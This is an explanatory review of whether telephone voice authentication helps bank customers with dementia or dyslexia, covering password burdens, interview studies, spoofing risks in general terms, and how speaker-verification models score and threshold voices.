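# Voice authentication for people with dementia or dyslexia, and its exposure to spoofing by synthetic speech

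## What voice authentication is and whom it is meant to help

Voice authentication confirms who a person is from the sound of their voice. Banks, tax offices and utilities use it mainly on the telephone, where staff cannot see the caller and have long relied on passwords and personal questions. It relies on speaker verification, in which a computer decides whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Speech recognition, which works out what words somebody said, is a different technology, although banks and newspapers often call both "voice recognition".

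Companies market voice authentication mostly as fast and secure. They have also said it helps people who find passwords hard, including many people with dementia or dyslexia. But anyone who talks to a customer can record them, and software can now produce new speech in a particular person's voice.

### One telephone call, two ways of logging in

A customer rings the bank to ask whether a pension payment has arrived. In the older version of the call, an automated system asks for the account number and then the first, third and fifth characters of a password. The customer has to recall the password, hold it in mind, spell it, count along to each requested character without losing their place, and key in or say each one. An agent then asks a couple of security questions, such as the amount of a recent payment, before the customer can ask about the pension.

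Knowledge-based authentication means proving identity by recalling a password, a PIN or a personal fact. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes technical standards for websites. Its *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines a cognitive function test as a task that requires the user to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. Remembering a password counts, and so do sums, puzzles and correct spelling. Giving one's own name, email address or phone number does not, because these stay the same from site to site. W3C gives a request for the first, third and fifth characters of a password as an example of bad practice, because a user with a stored password cannot simply paste it in and has to pick out the characters by hand. The guidance covers web content, not telephone calls, but the task is if anything harder by telephone, since a caller has nothing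 to paste into and no row of boxes to show which character comes next.

The same call is shorter with a voice check. In the version described in Lloyds Bank's customer guide, *Voice ID*, the caller enters account details as usual and then, when asked, says "My voice is my password". A computer compares the phrase with the customer's earlier recordings, and if they match, the caller can ask about the pension. The caller no longer has to recall a password, spell it, count through it or answer questions about past payments.

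Callers may still have to copy a row of digits from a bank card when entering account details. This is transcription, which W3C defines as a cognitive function test. Santander UK tried to remove that step too by pairing its voice check with a second check called Phone ID. In Finextra's *Santander introduces Voice and Phone ID authentication for UK phone banking*, Reza Attar-Zadeh, the bank's head of customer interactions, described the pair as "removing the need to remember and key in numbers".

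### Enrolment, the threshold and two kinds of error

Before the system can check a customer's voice, the customer has to enrol by recording it. At Lloyds this takes one call. Staff confirm the caller's identity in the usual way and ask for consent to record, and the caller repeats the passphrase until the bank has at least three strong recordings. The system uses these recordings to make a voiceprint, a stored list of numbers that represents the customer's voice.

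Enrolling can be hard for someone with a poor memory. HSBC tells customers who want to enrol but do not know their telephone security number that an agent will ask them extra security questions. Those who cannot answer must go to a branch with photo ID. Customers must therefore usually pass a memory test to enrol in a system that would spare them later ones, and the people who would benefit most from the voice check are the most likely to have to visit a branch to get it.

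On later calls, the system converts the new speech into numbers and scores how closely they match the voiceprint. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this comparison one-to-one verification, meaning that the system checks the caller against one claimed identity rather than searching everyone on file. The bank sets a threshold, and the system accepts any caller who scores above it.

Voice authentication can let in the wrong person (a false acceptance) or turn away the right one (a false rejection). Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that a customer usually scores 85 but only 62 with a sore throat, and that the customer's brother scores 66. A threshold of 60 admits both of them every time. A threshold of 70 keeps the brother out but also rejects the customer when they have a sore throat. No threshold can always admit the customer and reject the brother, because the brother's score is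 higher than the customer's lowest. Aware's *What Are Biometrics?*, a white paper from a company that sells such systems, says that raising the threshold for fingerprints, faces or voices gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches, which increases security and reduces convenience.

When Voice ID fails at Lloyds, staff go back to security questions, or to a security number or password. This is a minor nuisance for most customers, but a customer with dementia then has to recall the kind of information that the voice check was supposed to make unnecessary, perhaps after months without using the password. A bank that raises its match threshold to keep criminals out will also reject more genuine callers, which makes access harder for some of these customers.

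### Active and passive systems

Lloyds runs an active system, which asks the caller to say a set phrase. AIB NI's *What is Voice ID?* describes another, at a bank in Northern Ireland, that uses the same five words. Researchers call such systems text-dependent. A passive system listens while the caller talks normally, and researchers call it text-independent because any speech will do. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* tells customers that they don't need to say any particular words, and that the system will confirm who they are as soon as they start talking to staff.

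An active system requires the caller to notice a prompt, understand it and repeat a sentence, which is easy for most people but could defeat someone in a confused moment. A passive system doesn't require this, but it needs enough ordinary talk to work with, and a person who struggles to find words may supply less of it. The fixed phrase in an active system also helps criminals. Every customer says the same words and the bank publishes them, so an attacker knows exactly what to record or synthesise. Lloyds promises that it will never ring customers and ask them to repeat the passphrase, which suggests that a recording of it would be useful to an attacker. To fool a passive system, an attacker has to keep up a whole conversation in the false voice.

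### Dementia, mild cognitive impairment and dyslexia at the login step

WHO's *Dementia* (2026) defines dementia as a condition that affects memory, thinking and the ability to perform daily activities. Many diseases can cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease, and 57 million people had it in 2021. Early signs include forgetting recent events, difficulty with familiar tasks, and trouble following conversations or finding words. A customer with dementia may therefore forget a password, forget the answer to a question about last week's payment, or lose track of the call when logging in. Witherden's *Banking with dementia* reports that carers who replied to a December 2024 survey by the consumer group Which? described security questions as a "nightmare" for people with dementia.

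Dementia also gets worse over time, so a login method that suits someone in the year of diagnosis may not suit them three years later, and one successful test is not enough to tell whether it will.

Mild cognitive impairment is distinct from dementia and less severe. Alzheimer's Society's *Mild cognitive impairment (MCI)* describes it as problems with memory or thinking that cause difficulties but do not stop a person doing most everyday tasks. It can be an early sign of a disease that will lead to dementia, or it can have another cause, such as a sleep disorder or the side effects of medicines. It does not always progress. Research showing that a voice system works for people with mild impairment therefore does not establish that it works for people with dementia.

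Dyslexia affects different parts of the same task. To find an agreed definition, Carroll, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, surveyed 58 academics, teachers, psychologists and people with dyslexia, and accepted statements that more than 80% endorsed. The panel agreed that difficulties with reading fluency and spelling are the key markers at all ages and in all languages. These difficulties most often come with a weakness in processing the sounds of words, which can include weak phonological memory, the short-term memory for words and numbers just heard. Many people with dyslexia also have trouble retrieving letters in sequence. Weak working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, can add to these difficulties.

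Dyslexia can matter even in a spoken call, because a caller asked for the third and fifth letters of a word has to spell it in their head, in order, while somebody waits. Reading a password from a piece of paper is also difficult, and copying a six-digit code strains both reading and short-term memory. W3C lists dyslexia among the conditions that its rule on login should help.

Carroll and colleagues describe dyslexia as a "persistent and potentially lifelong" difficulty with fluent reading, which may remain challenging but no longer be disabling with good support. Their definition covers reading, spelling and the mental processing behind them. Dyslexia is not a voice disorder, and nothing in the definition implies that a dyslexic customer's voice will change from year to year. Dementia is a harder case for voice authentication because it can make people forget their passwords and may also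 change how they speak.

### The claim that voice login helps these customers

HSBC has explicitly presented voice authentication as a help to people with dementia. In *HSBC announces plans to become a dementia friendly bank*, a news report from about 2017, Francesca McDonagh, then HSBC's head of UK retail banking, said that customers "can simply use their voice as their password" without having to remember a PIN, and gave this as an example of making banking accessible to everyone. Lloyds Bank promises customers in general that once they have set up Voice ID they "won't need to remember extra security information". The charity Alzheimer's Society is more cautious. Its *Managing money as a person with dementia* notes that telephone banking normally requires a password and that a bank may be able to offer voice recognition instead. The charity presents this as an option to ask for and does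 not promise that it will work.

The argument for dyslexia is less direct. Renaud and Coles-Kemp (2022), in *Accessible and Inclusive Cyber Security*, argue that passwords shut out people with a range of impairments, including dyslexia, and that biometrics (checks on the body or voice) could be an alternative that does not depend on memory. They call for research on this and warn that some biometrics work much less fairly for some groups than for others. The paper is conceptual and does not include a trial of voice login.

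The evidence that companies offer is thin. When Lloyds launched its system, it said that a pilot with over 50,000 customers had checked that the technology would work for a diverse customer base, including vulnerable customers (Biometric Update, *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics*). A pilot of that size could have measured how often the system accepted customers with dementia, but the number of customers doesn't show how often it did. Aculab, a British firm that sells speaker verification, calls its product "virtually fraud-proof" and good for people who forget PINs. In Aculab's *A Voice Biometrics system that works with non-verbal speakers*, an employee with cerebral palsy and limited speech reports that the system verified him every time, whatever noises he made. This is encouraging evidence about false rejection, but it comes from one man, and the article doesn't describe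 him as having dementia or dyslexia. His test also doesn't measure resistance to fraud, because a system that accepted everybody would have passed it.

People who cannot manage a login often give their credentials to somebody else, and Renaud and Coles-Kemp observe that this trust is justified in most cases but not all. A further argument for voice authentication is that a customer cannot hand over a voice so easily. But this also excludes honest helpers. Lloyds, for example, tells customers that nobody else can use Voice ID on their behalf. Eight in ten of the carers in the Which? survey manage the day-to-day finances of the person they look after, so in many families the caller will not be the customer.

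### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The claim rests on three assumptions: that the person can enrol, that the voice stays recognisable afterwards, and that nobody else can produce it.

To enrol, a person has to complete the whole process, from the opening identity check to the repeated phrases. Interviews and surveys can help show whether people are able to do this, as would banks' records of who starts and who finishes enrolment.

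Researchers can measure whether the voice stays recognisable by recording the same people months or years apart and checking how their scores change, and by comparing error rates for speakers with and without dementia. Lloyds gives customers mixed guidance even about short-term changes. It says the system recognises them when they have a cold or sore throat, but also that it may fail if their voice is temporarily impaired.

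Spoofing means presenting a voice system with false speech in order to pass as someone else. It exploits the assumption that nobody else can produce the customer's voice. The simplest kind is a replay attack, in which the attacker plays a recording of the real customer over the phone. Text-to-speech software turns typed words into speech, and voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. Both produce synthetic voices, and a synthetic voice made to match a particular person is called a cloned voice. Human mimics can also spoof a system, without any software. If a stranger calls, speaks in their own voice and happens to score above the threshold, that is an ordinary false acceptance rather than spoofing. A system can be very good at preventing such false acceptances and still be easy to fool with a recording.

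HSBC tells customers that its systems will detect a recording and recognise an impostor imitating them, because a voice is as unique as a fingerprint. This assurance covers replay and mimicry but not cloned voices. Lloyds Bank makes the same comparison, yet advises customers who speak through a voice box or speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some of these devices produce the same voice. Laboratory attacks can show whether a given kind of fake speech gets past a given system. Public benchmarks, which are shared collections of real and fake speech, let researchers compare detection models, and incidents at banks show what has worked against live services. Hardly any of this work uses the voices of people with dementia or dyslexia.

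## Interviews and surveys on passwords, dyslexia and dementia

The case for voice login starts from the claim that people with dyslexia or dementia find passwords unusually hard. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys with them. Their answers support the claim, fairly strongly for dyslexia and with more gaps for dementia. They are weak evidence on whether voice login would work better, because the researchers mostly asked about passwords, codes and money, and about biometrics only in general.

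### Creating, remembering and typing passwords with dyslexia

*Accessible authentication* (Renaud, Johnson and Ophoff, 2021) gives the fullest account. The researchers interviewed 13 people with dyslexia, most of them in Scotland, about passwords, PINs and one-time codes. The volunteers included a builder, a chef and a dog trainer, and all but two had a diagnosis. The interviews lasted up to half an hour, and nearly all took place over Zoom. The researchers stopped when new interviews mostly repeated earlier ones, then sorted the transcripts into themes.

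The trouble starts when people create a password. One man described a site that rejected his password, then rejected a longer version without giving a reason. Another said he could not spell a new password the same way twice, so he fails when a site asks him to retype it. Some participants wanted short passwords because these are easier to recall, while others wanted sites to lift the maximum length so that they could use a whole familiar phrase.

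Some participants could not remember their passwords. One woman set up a password at a bank in China and forgot it within minutes because she had not written it down as she normally would. Another participant could not remember which letters she had replaced with symbols. She also reverses letters without noticing, and repeatedly types the same wrong version until an attempt works, without knowing why it did.

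How often people use a code greatly affects how easily they learn it. One woman had no trouble with six-digit door codes that she used most days, but needed months to learn one that she used once a month. She suspected that this was true of everybody. Most customers probably ring their bank's telephone service closer to once a month than once a day, so a telephone password is likely to be one of the harder ones to remember.

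One participant's experience was close to the telephone case. She had locked herself out of two work systems in one morning and had to submit an online ticket before a technician would help her by telephone. Support staff checked her identity by asking for the first and fourth characters of her password. W3C gives this partial-password test as an example of bad practice, and she had to pass it to regain access after failing another login. On a different day, she stood at an office door and could not remember what the number eight looked like.

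Helkala's *Disabilities and authentication methods* (2012) had already described several of these problems. According to Renaud and colleagues' summary, people with dyslexia retype passwords because of spelling mistakes, take longer to log in, and tend to have weaker passwords because they choose from a smaller range. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion combinations, while someone who sticks to words they can reliably spell may be choosing from a few thousand, which an attacker's software can try very quickly. Petrie and Schmeelk (2024), in *Towards Recommendations for the Universal Design of Online Authentication Systems*, class Helkala's paper among those that reason from what is known about a disability without asking the people who have it. The interviews provide those first-hand accounts, which broadly agree with Helkala's paper.

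### Disguised PINs, shared passwords and codes that expire

People with dyslexia have found ingenious ways to cope with passwords. One of Renaud and colleagues' participants used to write numerical passwords in his address book with a local dialling code in front, to make them look like telephone numbers. Another saves an invented contact in her phone, with her PIN as the last four digits of the number. Others reuse one password with small variations, keep a notebook or let the browser remember. Almost none had received or followed password advice meant for people with dyslexia. One man had stopped going to a supermarket because its car park machine required his full registration number and he kept transposing the digits.

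These methods work up to a point, but they weaken security. Alanazi, Renaud and Tal (2023) studied this problem in *Understanding the Impact of Dyslexia on Online Privacy and Security*. They recruited 14 people through dyslexia associations in Ireland and Saudi Arabia, interviewed them in English or Arabic, and analysed handwritten notes of the answers. Participants in both countries had much the same complaints, despite the different alphabets. Sharing a password was the most common risky habit, at 41% of the instances counted, followed by reusing one (29%) and writing one down (18%). The counts are rough, since every participant described at least one risky habit according to the paper's text, but 12% appear under "none" in its chart.

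One participant, who gives his password to family members when he needs help, said he always feels "exposed" afterwards. A voice check would remove one reason for sharing, since there would be no password to look up or spell.

These participants did not find one-time codes, the short numbers that a company texts to a customer, an easy alternative to passwords. They had to remember the digits, copy them in the right order and finish before the code expired. One person regularly ran out of time and needed a second message, or found the account locked. Some avoided shopping online. Participants suggested shorter codes and longer time limits.

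Eleven of the 14 had also fallen for phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation to obtain money or login details. Seven of the eleven had received awareness training, which several participants criticised for being full of small text. Alanazi and colleagues conclude that dyslexia puts people at higher risk. They may be right, and the participants' explanation that they cannot easily scrutinise a suspicious email is plausible. But the study had no comparison group without dyslexia, so it cannot show how much of the risk is due to dyslexia. It also concerns written messages, so it does not show whether the same people would be easier to fool on the telephone, where a criminal might try to record their voice.

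### What people think of biometrics

Renaud and colleagues asked their participants about alternatives to passwords. Most had used biometrics and had fairly good experiences with them, which the researchers attribute to the fingerprint and face checks on recent smartphones. Some disliked having to use a PIN when the check failed, and others worried about privacy. The researchers conclude that biometrics offer a "secure, usable and accessible alternative", with another method as a fallback where biometrics cannot be used.

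The participants' general approval of a phone feature is weak support for that conclusion, and the researchers report nothing about voice. With both a phone's fingerprint check and a bank's voice check, the user doesn't have to remember or spell anything, which is probably what these participants valued most. But nearly everything else that could go wrong is different. The phone's owner holds the device and can try again in private, while the bank's check happens over a telephone line, often with a member of staff waiting.

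Most participants in the Irish and Saudi interviews said they preferred security checks that use images or audio. The examples they gave were CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. One participant said she could handle a CAPTCHA if it had a voice. She wanted to listen to a computer instead of reading distorted letters. These answers do not show support for voice login, in which a computer checks the user's own speech.

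A more recent questionnaire had a similar result. In *Accessible authentication methods for persons with diverse cognitive abilities*, Di Campi and Luccio (2025) report that biometrics were the most accessible option in a survey of 34 adults. They recruited across a wide range of conditions, including dyslexia, Down syndrome, amnesia, attention disorders and autism. They define biometrics to include fingerprints, faces, irises, signatures and voices, so the result is only weak evidence about any one of these. They also write that biometric traits cannot be forgotten or stolen and are difficult to counterfeit. They are right about forgetting, but the claim about theft is doubtful for voices, which anyone within earshot can record.

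People can also like the idea of a biometric but fail to get it to work. Grindrod, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating authentication options for mobile health applications in younger and older adults*, gave 102 people a Samsung phone and four ways to log in: a four-digit PIN, a pattern drawn across dots, a password made of points on pictures, and a fingerprint sensor that the user swipes. Of the participants, 43 were aged 18 to 30 and 59 were 50 or over, and all scored in the normal range on a cognitive test. Each had to log in successfully 20 times with every method.

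The fingerprint login performed worst by a wide margin. It took 27 seconds on average, compared with under 5 for the PIN, and produced about 1.5 errors per login, compared with 0.02. Nearly all the younger participants (98%) completed the fingerprint trials, but only 76% of the older ones did. The sensor was an old design. Participants had made up their PINs shortly beforehand, so the experiment barely tested whether they would remember them months later. It does show that a login that requires no memorization can still exclude about a quarter of older users. The experiment did not include a voice check.

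### Fear of passwords among people with dementia

The most specific comments about logging in with dementia come from the design of a web app. PRIDE (Promoting Independence in Dementia) is a British programme that helps people with mild dementia plan activities and stay independent. In *A Web-Based Self-management App for Living Well With Dementia*, Lee, Csipke and colleagues (2023) describe turning its paper manual into a web app. They considered the login from the start and held three early consultations, first with three members of a public involvement group for dementia, then with a person with dementia, supporters and memory nurses, and then with a researcher who had delivered the programme.

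The people with dementia described a "fear" of having passwords. They felt that what a password protected was too important to lose if they forgot it, and they knew that writing it down was risky too. The professionals, who were mainly thinking about convenience, proposed letting the browser save the login details. The people with dementia were wary of this because anyone who picked up the device might then get at their personal information.

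The developers proposed a login without a password. A trained facilitator sets up the account. To log in, the user enters their initials and date of birth, and the system sends a single-use four-digit code to a telephone number already on file, by text message or automated voice call. Initials and dates of birth are hardly secret, so most of the security comes from having the right telephone.

The people consulted accepted this readily. One said that a date of birth is personal, never changes and would be hard to forget. The group that then tried a working version included four people with dementia and four supporters, who found the login easy. Later, a person with young-onset dementia and their partner used the app at home for a week and wrote that logging in was straightforward.

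The login still includes a cognitive function test, because the user must copy four digits, and W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* advises against making people copy content to log in. A short code evidently suited these users at this stage, but it might not for long. One person felt "lucid" enough to work through the steps for now but did not know how long that would last, and another wanted on-screen instructions as a reminder of the order. Many also said that an automated call might never reach them because their devices blocked unknown callers. A bank that rings its customers to set up voice login could have the same problem, and would be asking them to trust the kind of call they have learned to screen out.

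This was design work, and the evidence is informal. Lee and colleagues took notes but did no formal analysis, and they dropped a planned field test during the pandemic. All participants with dementia were at an early stage, and the app holds activity plans, not money. Still, the consultations show that some people with dementia want a login without a password and can use one that relies on something they own. Voice login would have to compete with that simpler option as well as with passwords.

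### When a carer takes over the login

Giebel, Halpin and colleagues (2023), in *The digitalisation of finance management skills in dementia since the COVID-19 pandemic*, interviewed 23 unpaid carers and seven people with dementia in the UK between February and May 2022. They asked about spending, banking, paying for care and legal arrangements, and logging in came up incidentally.

One carer looked after a man who still enjoyed checking that his pension had arrived and what interest he had earned. He did most of this online, but kept forgetting his passwords and locking himself out. She seemed to be always resetting them, and had told him to wait until she was home and not enter the wrong password three times. He could follow his finances well enough once somebody had got him past the login, so he is the sort of customer who might gain most from a voice check.

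In another family, a carer's partner had made unwise investments, and the bank persuaded him to give up online banking and put controls on his debit card. The carer now watches the account under a lasting power of attorney, a legal document that lets one person manage another's affairs. A voice check would not have helped, because it would have recognised him correctly and let him carry on.

In many of these families the carer did some or all of the banking. Nearly all the carers said they had received no support with this, and very little had come from banks. But four of the seven participants with dementia lived alone, and one of them, a 78-year-old man, ran all his finances online. People like him may have no one at home to reset a password, so a login they could manage unaided would help them more than it would help someone whose spouse already does the banking.

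The handover can begin before dementia. For *Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults*, Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey (2019) interviewed six American couples in which one partner, aged between 64 and 78, had mild cognitive impairment. They interviewed each couple together, partly so that the spouse could help when the partner with the impairment could not find the right words. The couples were comfortably off and were confident internet users. All had had some small mishap, such as a convincing fake email or a bogus product.

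Their precautions varied widely and did not depend on the time since diagnosis. One husband stayed beside his wife whenever she was online. One man with an impairment still made travel bookings himself, step by step, then asked his wife to check everything and pay. Two couples had taken no precautions. Mentis and colleagues sort these arrangements by what the person with the impairment loses. Constant supervision prevents mistakes but takes away privacy and independence. A light check lets the person keep doing things, at some risk.

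Partners passed passwords to each other in the same way. One man no longer knew any of his because his phone filled them in. His wife kept a typed list and had arranged for relatives to hold a backup. All six couples had wills and powers of attorney, but most had not planned who would take over their online accounts. One man doubted that his wife, who had never liked the technology, was the right person, and thought of asking a grandchild.

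Voice login does not allow this kind of sharing, so the bank has to give the carer separate access, perhaps by enrolling the carer too under a power of attorney. Otherwise, voice login would suit people in the early stages of dementia but hinder whoever has to help them later.

### Is age the problem, or the number of passwords?

A survey in Brazil suggests that these difficulties are not just an extreme form of ordinary ageing, and that a voice check will not necessarily help older customers more. Pilar, Jaeger and colleagues (2012), in *Passwords Usage and Human Memory Limitations*, interviewed 263 people aged 18 to 93 in Porto Alegre. They asked where each person used passwords, and whether they had ever forgotten one or mixed two up. Older people did not report more trouble, although the researchers had expected them to.

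Overall, 72% reported such problems. The figure was 78% for people aged 18 to 39, 75% for those aged 40 to 64, and 60% for those aged 65 or over. The number of places where people used passwords mattered more than age. Among people who used passwords in one to three places, 53% had forgotten or confused them, compared with 81% of those who used them in four to six places.

The number of uses had a modest correlation of 0.26 with reported trouble, so it accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in who reported trouble. Pilar and colleagues caution that they relied on people's memory of having forgotten things, and older people may have forgotten more of their lapses. The survey did not single out people with dementia, so it provides little evidence about them. Age is not a reliable substitute, since a person can have an ordinary memory for passwords at 80 or lose it to young-onset dementia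 at 55.

If the number of passwords is part of the problem, replacing one with a voice check should help customers of any age a little. But with a fallback like the one at Lloyds, a customer who enrols may still have as many things to remember, and will get less practice recalling them.

### The missing trials of voice login

The studies led by Renaud, Alanazi, Lee, Giebel and Mentis each involved people with dementia, dyslexia or mild cognitive impairment, but no participant logged in by voice. The direct way to find out whether voice login helps would be to let people with dementia or dyslexia enrol, use it for some months, and say whether they prefer it to their old method.

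Petrie and Schmeelk reviewed studies that asked older and disabled people about logging in, and drew 15 recommendations from them. Three concern biometrics. They are to use sound or touch to show people with visual disabilities where to put a finger or face, to offer an alternative to iris recognition for people who have no eyes or cannot open them, and to offer people with motor disabilities an alternative to any check that requires keeping still. The review names voice as a kind of biometric, but none of its recommendations deals with it. It lists people with dyslexia, but not people with dementia, among the groups that the recommendations support.

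Petrie and Schmeelk searched two computing libraries and Google Scholar, and they say that this was not yet a documented systematic review, so they could have missed a trial in a medical or speech-science journal. They found *I Always Have to Think About It First* (Hayes, Li and Wang, 2017), a two-page conference paper on how people with cognitive impairments log in. They group it with research on people with Down syndrome, and report from the two that people struggled to create and use passwords and were frustrated by error messages that did not show whether the username or the password was wrong. *Cognitive function vs. accessible authentication* (Ophoff, Johnson and Renaud, 2021) looked at alternatives to passwords for people with dyslexia, and likewise concluded that login designers had given accessibility too little thought.

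The closest thing to a favourable result on voice is second-hand. In their review of earlier work, Di Campi and Luccio cite a source as showing that people with memory impairments do better with biometrics than with passwords, particularly with fingerprint scans or voice recognition. Their summary does not give the number of people, their diagnoses or how often the system recognised them. This is a reason to run a proper trial, but it is much too little evidence to replace one.

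### How far a dozen volunteers can take the argument

Small interview studies are good at finding problems that few designers would have guessed, such as a customer forgetting what an eight looks like, or a call-blocking device stopping a login code from arriving. One credible account is enough to show that such a problem occurs. People in Scotland, Ireland and Saudi Arabia independently described the same trouble with spelling and sequence, so it is reasonable to think that this trouble is common.

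These interviews and surveys cannot show how common the problems are. Alanazi and colleagues found that 11 of their 14 participants had been victims of phishing. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 95%. Their sample was not random, and people who have had bad experiences with security are probably keener to talk about them. Renaud and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias among their volunteers, many of whom were already curious about the link between dyslexia and passwords. Those volunteers guessed, without measurements, that at least 80% of people with dyslexia have difficulties with passwords.

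The same arithmetic would apply to a small trial of voice login. If 13 customers with dementia each tried it once, a system that wrongly rejects one such customer in five would still accept all 13 about 5% of the time. With 50 customers, researchers could tell a rejection rate of one in five from one in fifty, since they would expect about ten rejections in the first case and one in the second. Telling one in twenty from one in fifty would take about 200 customers, and researchers would need to retest them as their dementia progressed.

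These samples leave out people whose experiences matter as much as the reported numbers. Lee and colleagues consulted people in the early stages of dementia. Giebel and colleagues included only people with dementia who had the mental capacity to take part, and relied on carers for an impression of the later stages. They also did all their interviews by telephone or Zoom, so everyone they interviewed could hold a conversation on a call. People with dementia who can no longer do that would also struggle with a voice check, and they are almost entirely absent from the evidence. People who hide their dyslexia are probably missing too, because they are unlikely to answer an advertisement for volunteers.

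## How a speaker-verification system decides who is speaking

No trials have tested voice login with people who have dementia or dyslexia, so predictions about how well it would serve them have to start from how the technology works. Banks rarely say which model they use, but most of the many models researchers have published share the same basic design.

### From a telephone call to 192 numbers

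Suppose a bank customer says "My voice is my password", which takes about two seconds. An ordinary telephone line samples the sound wave 8,000 times a second, so the phrase becomes about 16,000 measurements. A signal sampled at that rate cannot hold any frequency above 4,000 hertz, half the sampling rate. Much of the hiss of an "s" is above that limit, so the bank never receives part of what distinguishes one voice from another. The 58 real call-centre recordings in *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) have the same limit.

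The system then cuts the signal into short overlapping frames. *TitaNet* (Koluguri, Park and Ginsburg, 2021) describes an NVIDIA model of the same name that uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, so two seconds of speech gives 198 frames. For each frame, the system measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching the resolution of human hearing. The phrase is now a table with 198 rows and 80 columns.

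A neural network processes this table. Its early layers combine each frame with its neighbours to pick up patterns that a single frame cannot show, such as the way a vowel runs into the next consonant. These layers produce a set of numbers for every frame, so a longer recording gives more of them. A pooling layer then summarises the whole recording by calculating each feature's average and standard deviation (how much it varies) over all frames. In TitaNet, pooling leaves 3,072 numbers whether the customer spoke for two seconds or two minutes, and another layer condenses them to the 192 that make up the speaker embedding. The embedding from enrolment serves as the voiceprint.

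Enrolment usually gives the bank several recordings. The system can combine them by averaging their embeddings, as *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) did for a test on Chinese speech. Averaging reduces the effect of one hoarse or hesitant recording, but if the customer was tired throughout the enrolment call, all the recordings will share the problem.

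### Training the network to separate speakers

Engineers train the network to identify the speaker of each recording in a labelled set. TitaNet's training set had nearly five million recordings of 16,681 people, including some telephone speech. During training, the network has an extra final layer with a list of 192 numbers for each of these people, which acts as the centre of that person's recordings. Engineers remove this layer after training. The remaining network can produce an embedding for anybody, so a bank doesn't need to retrain it for each new customer.

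To name the training speakers correctly, the network only has to place each recording slightly nearer to its own speaker's centre than to any other. Verification needs wider gaps, because the bank will use the network on people who were not in the training set. Most recent models therefore use a loss, or training penalty, with an additive angular margin. If each embedding is an arrow from a central point, θ is the angle between a recording's arrow and its own speaker's centre, and θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another speaker j. For one recording:

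A = exp(s · cos(θ + m))

B = the sum of exp(s · cos θⱼ) over all the other training speakers

loss = −log(A / (A + B))

Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average loss. A cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and falls as they spread apart. The loss therefore shrinks when θ gets smaller and every θⱼ gets larger, so training pulls recordings of the same person together and pushes recordings of different people apart. The scale s magnifies differences between cosines, and the margin m makes the correct speaker look further away than they are. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, set s to 30 and m to 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees.

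Suppose there are only two training speakers, and a recording lies 40 degrees from its own speaker's centre and 50 degrees from the other's. Without a margin, A / (A + B) is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02, so training would hardly change anything. The margin raises the 40 degrees to 51.5 in the formula. The ratio then drops to 0.36, the loss rises to 1.03, and training keeps moving the recording towards its own speaker's centre.

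A large margin is hard to satisfy at the start of training. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) start most of their models with no margin, raise it gradually to 0.2, and finish with a short round at 0.5 on longer recordings.

Engineers also add noise, echo and telephone compression to copies of the training recordings, and keep the speaker labels unchanged. To reduce the loss, the network must give clean and degraded recordings of the same voice similar embeddings. This makes the system more tolerant of a poor phone connection or a noisy kitchen.

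### Comparing a call with the voiceprint

Most current systems compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. In an invented example with three numbers per list, the voiceprint is a = (2, 1, 2) and a new call is b = (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the score is 8 / 9, or 0.89. A different caller with c = (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, gives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and a score of 4 / 9, or 0.44. Doubling every number in b would leave its score at 0.89, because the score depends only on the direction of the arrow.

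Ehghaghi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification in Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trials*, applied TitaNet to recordings from a drug trial and found that the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were equal at a threshold of 0.74. At that threshold, the system would accept b and reject c.

Raw scores can mislead, because some voices resemble many others. A stranger may score 0.60 against a customer with a common sort of voice, while 0.60 against a very distinctive one would be strong evidence. Score normalisation corrects for this. In the version that Desplanques and colleagues used, called adaptive s-norm, the system compares the voiceprint with a cohort of other people and takes the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the closest scores. It does the same for the new call to get μ₂ and σ₂, and then calculates:

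normalised score = ½ × [(raw − μ₁) / σ₁ + (raw − μ₂) / σ₂]

If both standard deviations are 0.05, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 4 when both means are 0.40, but 2 when both means are 0.50. Li and colleagues combined this method with a correction for recording quality and reduced their error rate on a list of hard comparisons from 0.73% to 0.55%.

If everyone in the cohort is young, an 80-year-old customer's voice may seem more distinctive than it is, and other 80-year-olds could get normalised scores that are too high when compared with it.

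### Moving the threshold

The invented scores below represent ten calls by customers and ten by impostors speaking in their own voices.

| Caller | Scores |
|---|---|
| The customer | 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 |
| Someone else | 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.25, 0.17 |

At five possible thresholds, the system would make these errors:

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
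|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.67 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.73 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. Here it is 20%, at a threshold of 0.67. Researchers like the EER because it reduces a table to one number, but they find the threshold after they know the right answers, while a bank has to choose its threshold in advance.

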